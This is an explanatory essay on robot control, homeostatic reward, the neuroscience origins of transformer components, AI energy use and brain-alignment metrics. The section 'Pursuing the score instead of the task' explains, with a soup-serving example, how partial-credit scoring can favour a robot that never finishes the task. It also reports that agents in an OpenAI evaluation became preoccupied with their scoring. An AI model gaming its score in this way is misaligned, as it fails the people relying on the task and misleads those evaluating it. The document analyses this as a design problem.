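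A controller can nevertheless adapt to a body it was not designed for. Physical Intelligence collected most of its laundry-folding data on small, light robots, then tested its π0.7 model on a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The model succeeded in folding shirts 80% of the time. On the small robots, human operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the large arms π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited those arms better.

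Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded shirts with them, succeeded 80.6% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person using their own hands. The company also ran the test itself, and the training data included the large arms doing other tasks. Even so, the result suggests that designing a robot's body and controller together can make control easier but isn't necessary for some delicate tasks.

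### Moravec's observation and the robots of 2026

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that chess and logic are easy for computers, but things people do without effort, such as walking or recognising a face, are hard. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning was recent. Zador and colleagues think the pattern still holds. They note that the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture, and that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. But there are exceptions, such as phones, which now routinely recognise faces, and the controllers Zador and colleagues mention that race drones at the level of human champions.

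Robot results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *LM-X* (2026) compares its own model with two others on real robots, after all three received the same extra training on each task. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes software that connects GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, to a simulated robot without using any network trained to control robots. Its tests included the simulated half of a benchmark from *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) designed to cover precision, memory, long tasks and unfamiliar scenes and instructions.

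| System | Task and conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Real robots, tasks seen in training | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 | Real robots, new tasks or new pairings of task and robot | 60–80% |
| LM-X | Seven tasks on four kinds of real robot, 20 trials each | 73.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, from Nvidia | The same seven tasks | 50.7% |
| π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model | The same seven tasks | 36.4% |
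| GPT-6 Astra with Auriga | 42 simulated tabletop tasks | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra with Auriga | 50 simulated kitchen tasks | 73.2% |

Long tasks remain harder than short ones. In the simulated kitchens, Auriga's success rate was 92.2% on single-step tasks but 57.5% on multi-step tasks of kinds not in the benchmark's training data. Ai and colleagues found that just asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer did not work, but it could load the air fryer when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. They then trained another model on those instructions to take the person's place.

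Small changes to a scene can also cause failures. Kadam and Parsa report that one vision-language-action model averaged 97.1% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. LIBERO-PRO changes details such as the positions of objects, and the best such model on its leaderboard scored 53%, according to *HexaShell* (2026). The two scores come from different leaderboards and possibly different models, but Kadam and Parsa also describe evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes. Reported scores on LIBERO-PRO for agents built on general language models range from 94% to 98.8%, though each evaluation used its own chosen subset of the tests.

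Tests on real robots involve few trials because people have to reset the scene each time. Chen and colleagues use ten trials per task, and three people score each trial without knowing which model they are watching. Blind scoring protects against bias, but with so few trials the results can still be due to luck. A robot that succeeds half the time in the long run would succeed at least seven times in about one in six sets of ten trials.

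### Bodily needs and training signals

The rules for learning from reward in animals and machines do not explain why something is rewarding in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin's answer starts from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a narrow range. They define drive as the distance between the body's current state and the state it needs, and reward as the reduction in drive. For a single need, a simple version is:

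D = (h* − h)²

reward = D before − D after

Here h is the current level, h* is the level the body needs, and D is the drive. The full theory combines several needs and allows other exponents. Suppose a snack raises an animal's energy by one unit. If the animal is four units short, its drive falls from 16 to 9 and the reward is 7. If it is one unit short, the drive falls from 1 to 0 and the reward is 1. If it is full, the drive rises from 0 to 1 and the reward is −1.

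The theory also gives a reason for animals to value early rewards more than late ones. An animal that starts four units short and eats until it is full gains a total reward of 16. If it first lets the shortage grow to nine units, it loses 65 and later gains 81, again a total of 16. With no preference for early rewards, nearly starving first would not reduce its total reward. If later rewards count for less, nearly starving first gives a lower total. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when an animal with such a preference maximises its reward, it also keeps its body as close as possible to the state it needs, with early departures from that state counting most. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt, where the dopamine response depends on both the taste and the animal's need for sodium.

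A language model has no comparable bodily need. Its general tendencies come from its training, including rewards for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, and its goal in a particular task comes from instructions. For the robot model π0.7, people rated recordings of robots from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes. The model trained on both good and bad recordings with these labels attached. In use, the engineers always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes, so for this robot, doing a task well means doing it the way that earned a 5 from the raters.

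Engineers can also give a program simulated needs. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* takes this approach to study feeding. The required level in such a program is a number someone chose, whereas an animal will die if it strays too far from the levels its body needs.

### Pursuing the score instead of the task

A training signal can reward something other than what its designers wanted. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for robots in simulated homes, gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. A robot's score on a task is the fraction of the goal conditions it meets, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026).

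Suppose the task is to serve soup, and the score is the fraction of four conditions met: a bowl, a spoon and a napkin are on the table, and hot soup is in the bowl. One robot attempts all four. It succeeds 60% of the time, but otherwise it spills the soup, knocks things over and meets only one condition, so its average score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Another robot lays the table and never touches the soup, so it always scores 0.75. Training that maximises the average score would favour the second robot, even though it never completes the task.

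If only complete successes counted, the ranking would reverse, with the first robot scoring 0.6 and the second 0. Partial credit is still useful because it distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that barely starts. Chen and colleagues report both measures for their simulated tasks, so readers could spot a robot that collects points without finishing.

Animals can be misled in a similar way. An animal cannot measure the nutrients in food as it eats, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates them from taste and other sensations in the mouth. Very tasty food can make the estimate too high, and the animal overeats. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that software agents in an OpenAI evaluation had become preoccupied with how it was scored.

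### Acting without a body

Zador and colleagues argue that physical experience gives an animal an understanding that text cannot supply. A child has spent months picking things up before she learns the word "heavy", while a language model learns it from the words that appear around it. Even if they are right, much useful work doesn't require handling objects, and they acknowledge that language models can write and debug working code. AlphaEvolve, a programming agent that Google DeepMind described in 2025, repeatedly rewrites a program, runs it, scores the result and builds on the best versions. Google DeepMind says one of the resulting programs, which assigns jobs to Google's computers, frees an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

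A model may not need experience of a body, even to control one. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled the simulated robot in Chen and colleagues' benchmark by looking at images and choosing where the gripper should go next. It had no robot training but succeeded 22.5% of the time, more often than any model trained for robot control then on the leaderboard. It almost never succeeded at tasks that required precision.

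The Auriga software raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate to 57.7%, but controlling the arms was still a weakness. In a smaller diagnostic test, its developers compared basic control of the arms with a version in which objects could move without arms. Auriga closed 68.3% of the gap between the two, leaving about a third. All these results come from simulation, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, does not fully reproduce contact between objects, inaccurate movements or sensor noise.

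Programming suits an agent without a body partly because mistakes in software are often easy to reverse. The agent can test a change on a copy and restore the old version if the change fails. Payments and emails are harder to take back, so success at programming is weaker evidence that an agent will handle them well.

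## How much biology still guides the builders

Some parts of current AI clearly came from biology. Convolutional networks were inspired by the cat's visual cortex, and temporal-difference learning grew out of experiments on animals. Most parts of language models, by contrast, came from engineers who wanted networks to train faster or translate better, though several resemble something in the brain. The history of language models matters to a dispute over whether AI's next advances will come from neuroscience or from more computing power.

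### The parts of a language model

| Part | Did it come from biology? | Did engineers need biology to find it? | Does a more biological version help now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial unit | Yes, from a simplified neuron | Historically yes, though statisticians also use weighted sums | No clear gain |
| Attention (draws on the relevant parts of the text) | Not from neuroscience, on the published record | Probably not | Unclear |
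| Normalisation (keeps activity in a steady range) | No, though neurons do something similar | No | Unclear |
| Residual connection (adds a layer's input to its output) | No | No | Unclear |
| Next-word training | Slightly, through psychology | Probably not | Not clearly |
| Reinforcement learning | Partly, from animal behaviour | It helped, alongside control theory | Unclear for language models |

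The artificial unit began as a simplified neuron, but engineers have since changed it for other reasons. Noam Shazeer proposed a gated version called SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as the most widely used variant in recent models. It multiplies two weighted sums of the same inputs:

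y = Swish(Σ wᵢxᵢ) × Σ vᵢxᵢ

The Swish function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If the two sums are 2 and 3, Swish turns the 2 into 1.76, and the output is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. If the first sum is −2 instead, the output is about −0.7, so the first sum acts as a gate on the second. Shazeer attributed the improvement to "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons for it poorly understood.

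Engineers developed normalisation to shorten training. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) adapted an earlier engineering method to work on one example at a time. The program subtracts the average of a layer's totals from each total and divides the result by their spread. Totals of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do totals of 20, 40 and 60. Neurons do something similar when the activity of neighbouring cells scales down a cell's response. Neuroscientists call this divisive normalisation, and *Normalizing the Normalizers* (2016) discusses it alongside the engineering methods. Meta's Llama models use a simpler version, whose inventors dropped the subtraction to save computing time. This change also brought the method slightly closer to the biological one.

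*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (Kaiming He and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual connections to image recognition because accuracy fell when networks became very deep. With a residual connection, a layer that receives x and computes F(x) passes on x + F(x). If changing x would not help, the layer can output F(x) = 0 and pass x on unchanged.

Next-word training has roots in information theory and speech recognition, where engineers predicted words by counting which ones tended to follow others. Psychology also contributed through the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who in 1990 trained a small network to predict the next word so he could study how word order could reveal the structure of language. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to reward a language model's better answers, combines psychologists' work on trial and error with engineers' work on optimal control.

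### Where attention came from

Zador and colleagues write that several advances, including attention, each came from "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding". They say attention draws on how the cortex allocates processing to relevant inputs, and they cite two papers. A 1985 study of monkeys by Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone found that when two objects fell within a neuron's receptive field, the neuron responded mainly to the one the monkey was attending to. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention for machine translation.

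Bahdanau and colleagues wanted to fix a problem with long sentences. Earlier translation networks squeezed the whole source sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length and produced the translation from that list. In one long sentence about doctors, such a network turned "his status as a health care worker" into the French for "his state of health". The new network kept a separate list, hⱼ, for each source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it gave every source word a relevance score, eⱼ, and took a weighted average of the lists:

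αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σ exp(eₖ)

c = Σ αⱼhⱼ

The weights αⱼ add up to 1, and c is the weighted average that the network uses. To translate "the man" into French, the network has to use both words, because "the" becomes *l'* only before words such as *homme*. If "the" scores 1 and "man" scores 0, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the average contains information about both. Translation quality rose from 17.82 to 26.75 on a standard measure for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

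"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" cites no neuroscience study. The closest earlier method that Bahdanau and colleagues discuss is a network that generates handwriting. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled that school translation exercises had partly inspired him, because a translator's gaze moves back and forth between the two texts. This observation about human behaviour links the paper's attention mechanism loosely to psychology, but not to the cortex.

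*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The transformer drops the recurrent network that earlier systems had usually combined with attention. A recurrent network processes words one after another and carries information forward from each step to the next. Attention can process all the words in parallel during training, connects any two words in a single step, and needs less calculation for ordinary sentences. With 512 numbers per token, an attention layer needs roughly a sixteenth of the calculation of a recurrent layer for a 32-token sentence. The advantage disappears at about 512 tokens, because the amount of calculation in attention grows with the square of the text's length.

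Vaswani and colleagues cite no neuroscience among their paper's 40 references. Removing recurrence also made their design less like a brain, which, as Zador and colleagues themselves stress, is full of feedback connections. Some newer language models have brought recurrent layers back, mainly to process long texts with fewer computing resources.

Attention in a transformer resembles attention in the cortex in giving more weight to relevant inputs. But it does not save computation by ignoring the rest, because the network has to calculate a score for every earlier token. Bahdanau and colleagues listed this extra calculation as a drawback of their method. In a survey of brain-inspired computing, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) say only that transformer attention mirrors processes in the cortex, which is easier to defend than saying it was derived from them. Researchers do not cite everything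 that influences them, but the papers that introduced attention give no sign that it came from a particular neuroscience finding.

### The case for more neuroscience

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and co-founder of DeepMind, and three colleagues argued that few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent system work, so it makes sense to study the brain, which does. Neuroscience can suggest new algorithms. It can also show that an existing algorithm has a counterpart in the brain, which is a reason to keep developing it. They were mainly interested in what the brain computes and by what procedure, and they treated biological plausibility as a guide, not a strict requirement.

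Zador and colleagues make a more urgent case in their draft of October 2026, which grew out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers. They argue that AI has three weaknesses that larger models alone are unlikely to fix. It handles the physical world badly, it stops learning after training, and it uses too much energy and data. For the physical world, they recommend designing a robot's body and controller together and training robots to predict the results of their own actions. They also want robots to have layers of control, with formal safety guarantees for the simple lower layers and learning in the upper ones.

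For learning, they propose several memory systems that change at different speeds, with dopamine-like signals controlling when and where learning happens. To reduce inefficiency, they propose hardware and algorithms that, like the brain, do little work when little is happening. They expect a coarse electronic model of the mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, to be feasible within five years. Their long-term target is a computer that matches today's large AI clusters while using less than a kilowatt.

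The gaps are a better argument for this programme than the history is. Attention, the most recent breakthrough that Zador and colleagues credit to neuroscience, does not fit their account. A list of successes also leaves out failed attempts. Etter favours brain-inspired methods but acknowledges a long history of failures, which he suggests often reflect how little we understand about the brain. He may be right, but if we treat every failure as evidence that we need more neuroscience, no result can count against the approach.

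### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton drew a different conclusion from AI's history in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in researchers' knowledge of a problem. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and vision. Building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then stalls while computing power keeps getting cheaper. He thought search and learning were the methods that could keep improving.

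The essay does not rule out borrowing from biology. Sutton helped create temporal-difference learning, which makes good use of more computing power. He objects to building in facts that a system could learn for itself. Convolution does this to some extent by assuming that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a useful pattern can appear anywhere in an image.

More computing power also helps little without a design that can use it. Residual connections made very deep networks trainable, and the transformer could use many processors at once. Zador and colleagues are right that major advances have needed new ideas as well as larger networks, but most of the ideas behind the transformer came from engineering.

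### Evidence that could decide between them

A fair test would be to train a standard design and a more biological one with the same data and computing power, then repeat the comparison at several network sizes. The result would support Zador and colleagues if the biological design kept its advantage as the networks grew, and Sutton if that advantage disappeared.

The closest thing to such a test comes from vision. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared vision transformers with convolutional networks, which use a structure taken from biology, on different amounts of training data. The convolutional networks did better with about 1.3 million images, and the transformers with 300 million. This supports Sutton's argument, but it also suggests that biological ideas are more useful in fields where data will stay scarce, such as rare diseases.

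Other comparisons have found little or no gain from biology. A real neuron generally either excites or inhibits all the cells it connects to, a pattern known as Dale's principle, whereas an artificial unit can do both. Etter reports that networks that obey the principle can train as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that inhibition centres and standardises the excitatory signals, much as normalisation does. However, the restriction does not improve training. Learning rules that a brain might use have yet to match backpropagation at the scale of a modern language model.

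The three gaps described by Zador and colleagues give mixed evidence on how much builders still need biology. GPT-6 Astra's results with simulated robots suggest that general training can close part of the physical gap. Making a model larger does not enable it to keep learning, so closing the learning gap requires a new method, which need not come from the brain.

### Comparing energy use

Zador and colleagues contrast the about 50 gigawatt-hours used to train a frontier language model with the about 20 watts used by a human brain. The first figure is total energy and the second is a rate, so comparing them requires a time period. Over twenty years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, so 50 gigawatt-hours would run roughly 14,000 brains for that long.

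Their paper does not specify whether the 50 gigawatt-hours include cooling or earlier experiments. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, Meta reports 30.84 million hours of processor time on processors that draw up to 700 watts each, or at most about 21.6 gigawatt-hours. This excludes the rest of the computers, cooling and chip manufacture. The brain's 20 watts also exclude a great deal, including the rest of the body, food production, teachers' work and evolution.

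The comparison looks very different for a single answer. In *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google estimated that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours. That figure includes the AI processors, the computers that host them, idle spare machines and data-centre overheads such as cooling. It excludes training, outside networks and the user's own device. Counting only the active AI processors would give 0.10 watt-hours.

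A brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in about 43 seconds, so a person who spends five minutes writing a similar answer uses more energy in the brain alone. But the person's brain would have used nearly as much energy daydreaming for those five minutes, while the AI processors do much less work without a prompt. The median is also a poor guide to the energy used by long reasoning or software agents, which can be far more than a short reply takes.

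Each answer from a model also accounts for a share of the energy used in training, and that share shrinks as people use the model more. If a model took 50 gigawatt-hours to train and gives 100 billion answers before it is replaced, the share is 0.5 watt-hours per answer. If it gives only a billion, the share is 50 watt-hours. The brain uses far less energy to learn, but for a short answer, a heavily used model can use only slightly more energy than a brain, or even less.

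### Neuromorphic hardware

Computers keep memory and processing apart, and Zador and colleagues attribute much of AI's energy use to moving data between them, which takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Synapses store information where the brain uses it, and only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment. Engineers have found some similar savings without copying the brain. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 language model, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token.

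Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more directly. Intel's Loihi 2 runs networks of units that send spikes, and computes only when a spike arrives. Zador and colleagues call the energy savings substantial for sparse workloads but give no measurements. In a 2021 survey of results on the original Loihi, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel found little or no benefit for conventional networks that pass signals only forwards, but savings of several orders of magnitude for some networks that relied on feedback and the timing of spikes.

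*Benchmarking Keyword Spotting Efficiency on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2018), by Peter Blouw and colleagues, tested the original Loihi on recognising a spoken phrase. Loihi used about a hundredth as much energy as a graphics processor and about a fifth as much as a conventional low-power AI chip, with similar accuracy. These figures exclude the power each device draws when idle. The test also processed one recording at a time, whereas graphics processors are most efficient when handling many together.

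The savings for language models have been smaller so far. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Steven Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million weights to the chip. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformer models on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. The model had less than a twentieth as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards.

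A chip can also copy the brain's arrangement of memory without using spikes. IBM's NorthPole places memory beside its processing units. In 2023 Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported that the chip processed 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a graphics processor made with comparable manufacturing technology. But each chip holds only 224 megabytes, so storing the uncompressed weights of Llama-3.1-8B would take more than 70 chips.

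## Testing whether a network works like a brain

A network's design history is weak evidence of how the finished network works, so neuroscientists also compare its activity with recordings from brains. They present the same images or sentences to both and calculate how closely the activity matches statistically, a measure called brain alignment. Many researchers have taken a high score as a sign that the network and the brain work in similar ways. Recent studies give several reasons for caution, because a network can match the recordings well and still rely on features that the brain does not appear to use.

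### Predicting neurons from artificial units

The most common measure uses regression, which finds the weighted sum of some numbers that best predicts another number. Suppose researchers are recording a neuron in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. They show the monkey several hundred images and note the neuron's firing rate for each. They run the same images through a network, take the activity of every unit in one layer, and find the weights on those units that best reproduce the firing rates. They then use the same weights to predict the neuron's response to images that they left out of the fitting:

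R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

R² is the share of the variation in the neuron's responses that the prediction explains. For example, if the predictions for three new images are 14, 20 and 26 spikes per second and the neuron actually fires at 12, 20 and 28, the squared errors add up to 8. The squared differences between the actual rates and their average of 20 add up to 128, so R² is 1 − 8/128, or about 0.94.

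Testing on new images matters because a layer can have thousands of units, enough to fit a few hundred responses perfectly by chance. Researchers also usually penalise large weights, and many adjust the score because a neuron's response to the same image varies. They often try every layer and report the best one. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* points out that this practice assumes one layer corresponds to one brain area, although modern networks often have far more layers than the visual system has areas.

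### Comparing similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis avoids matching units to neurons. It compares which stimuli each system treats as alike. For each pair of stimuli, researchers calculate:

dissimilarity = 1 − correlation between the two patterns of activity

Two identical patterns score 0 and two unrelated ones score 1. The scores for all pairs form a grid, or matrix, with the stimuli listed along the top and down the side. For example, the stimuli might be pictures of a ginger cat, a grey dog and an orange car.

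| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Dog and car | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The alignment score is the correlation between the brain's column and the network's. Network A scores about 0.997 because its numbers rise and fall with the brain's, even though they are smaller. Network B, which puts the ginger cat close to the orange car, scores about −0.56. With only three pairs, a strong correlation could easily occur by chance, so real studies use many more stimuli.

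The two measures can disagree because regression can give zero weight to units that resemble nothing in the brain, while the similarity matrix includes every unit. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. With regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as other people's brain activity did, or better, in almost every visual region. With similarity matrices, the models showed no such sign of doing as well as other people's brain activity.

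This affects a proposed standard for calling a model brain-like. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) suggests that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. Some of Höfling and colleagues' models would meet this standard with one measure but not with the other. Very different models, including one trained on video and one trained to match images with captions, also tied for the best match to many regions. Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test of whether a model reproduces how much each region of the visual cortex resembles the others. This pattern is very similar from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed the test.

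### How alignment in vision rose and then fell

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* that networks trained to recognise objects could predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that a network trained only to classify objects matched these neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. This result suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped that part of the brain, and that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by building better image classifiers.

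Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score in 2018 to track this progress. Anyone can submit a model to this online ranking, which tests it on private data from dozens of experiments on brains and behaviour. Linsley and colleagues found that models on Brain-Score matched neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%. At that accuracy, the best models explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. As accuracy rose further, the match got worse.

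They found a similar reversal in recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. They tested hundreds of models from a public library, all given final training on ImageNet in a standard way. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. But EVA-02, a 2023 model that was among the most accurate, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate models, those with more training data and higher accuracy tended to match the brain better. Among the more accurate ones, no feature of design or training explained which models matched it better.

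A third dataset, from an online game called ClickMe, suggests a reason. Players taught a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the most informative parts of each picture. Linsley and colleagues compared the highlighted areas with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. A network trained on adversarial examples matched people best, and more accurate networks matched them much less well. Vision transformers often relied on backgrounds and even watermarks. A network that relies on watermarks may do well on internet photographs and fail on pictures taken with a phone.

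Linsley and colleagues' remedy, harmonization, penalizes a network during training when it relies on different pixels from those people highlighted. Harmonized networks made more human-like decisions and matched IT significantly better. This shows that current network designs can be more brain-like than ordinary training makes them.

The decline is unlikely to be an artefact of accurate models making few errors. Having few errors limits how closely a model's errors can agree with people's, but even a perfect classifier could match the firing of neurons. But the decline may not hold for every kind of model and recording. In Höfling and colleagues' video study, the best overall match to human visual cortex came from V-JEPA 2, a recent family of models that learn by predicting missing parts of videos.

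### Predicting the network from the brain

Using regression to predict a brain's neurons from a network's units can hide features that the network has and the brain lacks. Suppose one unit responds to animals and another to watermarks, while all the recorded neurons respond to animals. The regression can predict the neurons perfectly by ignoring the watermark unit, for a score of 100%. In the reverse direction, the neurons can predict the animal unit perfectly but not the watermark unit at all, so the average score is 50%.

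Muzellec and Kar ran this test in both directions in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2026), using networks to predict the responses of macaque IT neurons and the neurons to predict the responses of the networks' units. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and another 300 showing the same objects in altered styles, such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The best-matching networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units poorly. When Muzellec and Kar used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, the results were similar in both directions.

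The team could record only a small sample of neurons (*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), an earlier conference abstract, reports 288 recording sites in two macaques), so a unit that seems to have no counterpart might match a neuron nobody recorded. The comparison between monkeys helps to answer this objection, because if small samples were the whole problem, one monkey's neurons should also have trouble predicting another's. Some of the unmatched units could still have counterparts in other visual areas.

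The units that the neurons could predict were also better at predicting behaviour, so the distinction matters for anticipating how people will respond to an image. In a later talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec said that making networks larger or better at a single task improved the usual score but lowered the reverse one, while training on several meaningful tasks could improve both. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) describes another approach, controlling how activity varies across a layer. This raised a combined score from about 20% to 31%, although the networks became somewhat worse at predicting neurons.

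Units that seem to do the same job as a brain area can also differ from it. People have brain regions that respond most strongly to faces, and trained networks develop units that do the same. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) compared responses to 515 natural images. The face region's average responses were almost identical from person to person, with a typical correlation of 0.98 after adjusting for noise. The correlation for the best network's face units was 0.32 lower. A regression could predict the face region's responses without these units, but not from them alone.

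Most such comparisons use recordings from animals or people who are only looking at images. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, found that 38 networks predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) slightly less well when monkeys had to tell objects apart than when they only looked. The drop was much larger for responses 170–200 milliseconds after the image appeared than for those at 70–100 milliseconds. Feedback has more time to affect the later responses, and most image networks have no feedback connections.

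Models with these differences can still be useful tools. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design images that made neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire more strongly than natural images did. Höfling and colleagues accept the usual measures for choosing such tools but want stronger evidence for claims that a model and a brain use similar procedures.

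### The grid-cell dispute

A resemblance can also depend on choices researchers make while building a network. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell in its brain fires at regularly spaced places that form a triangular pattern across the floor. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to track its position from its speed and direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like activity, although nobody had built the pattern in. A simulated agent with this network was better at finding goals and could take shortcuts. These results do not establish that any system that learns to track its position will develop grid cells, or that this is why brains have them.

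Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most learned the task, but few developed grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended heavily on the training targets, which were the activities of simulated place cells. Place cells fire when an animal is at a particular location. Grids tended to appear when each simulated cell was active at its preferred location and suppressed in a ring around it, provided the active area and the ring had suitable widths. Grids tended to disappear when the simulated place cells were more realistic.

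Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that their mathematical theory already explained which choices produce grids, so the failure of other choices was no surprise. Both sides therefore agree that the details matter, but they disagree about whether the details that produce grids reflect something true of brains. If researchers choose settings because they produce grids, the grids are not independent evidence about why animals have them. Banino and colleagues' navigation results show that grid-like activity can be useful, but showing that the same training pressures produced it in the brain requires evidence from animals.

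### Language models and brain recordings

Researchers measure alignment for language much as they do for vision. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes a typical procedure. People listen to or read stories in a brain scanner, and researchers run the same text through a language model. They fit a regression on some of the stories and use it to predict brain activity during the others. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

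A network can easily get a good score on stories for the wrong reason, because brain signals change slowly and neighbouring moments look alike. If the moments used for fitting and testing come from the same passage, any feature that also changes slowly can predict the signal, even if it has nothing to do with language. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed this in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). When they divided neighbouring moments between fitting and testing, a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted the signal better than language models did. In one widely used dataset, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for all of an untrained model's apparent match to the brain.

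*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter controls to three sets of brain recordings. A language model predicted brain activity better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none of these did it also beat the strictest controls, which included random features and the model's own features shifted in time. The models also failed a separate test of whether their pattern of similarity to different parts of the brain resembled the pattern found between brain recordings. To check that this test could detect a real match, Jia put a brain recording in the model's place. The recording passed in one dataset but failed in a second, which makes the models' failures on this test harder to interpret in the second dataset. The study is a single author's reanalysis of processed data, and Jia does not claim that language models can never align with brains.

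Timing probably does not explain every positive result. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compared seven models with brain recordings from speakers of English, Chinese and French, and found that alignment depended on the languages in a model's training data. All the models received the same text in each language, so the text's timing cannot easily explain why different models did well in different languages. The models probably capture something about language, but a raw alignment score does not show how much.

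### Removing the brain-like parts

Even a real match does not show whether the matching parts of a model help produce its answers. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues tested this with a pattern-completion task in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (2026). People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the missing eighth, in this case B. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity whenever their eyes settled on an icon. Language models received the same patterns as words or symbols, such as "cup cup cup pen cup cup cup".

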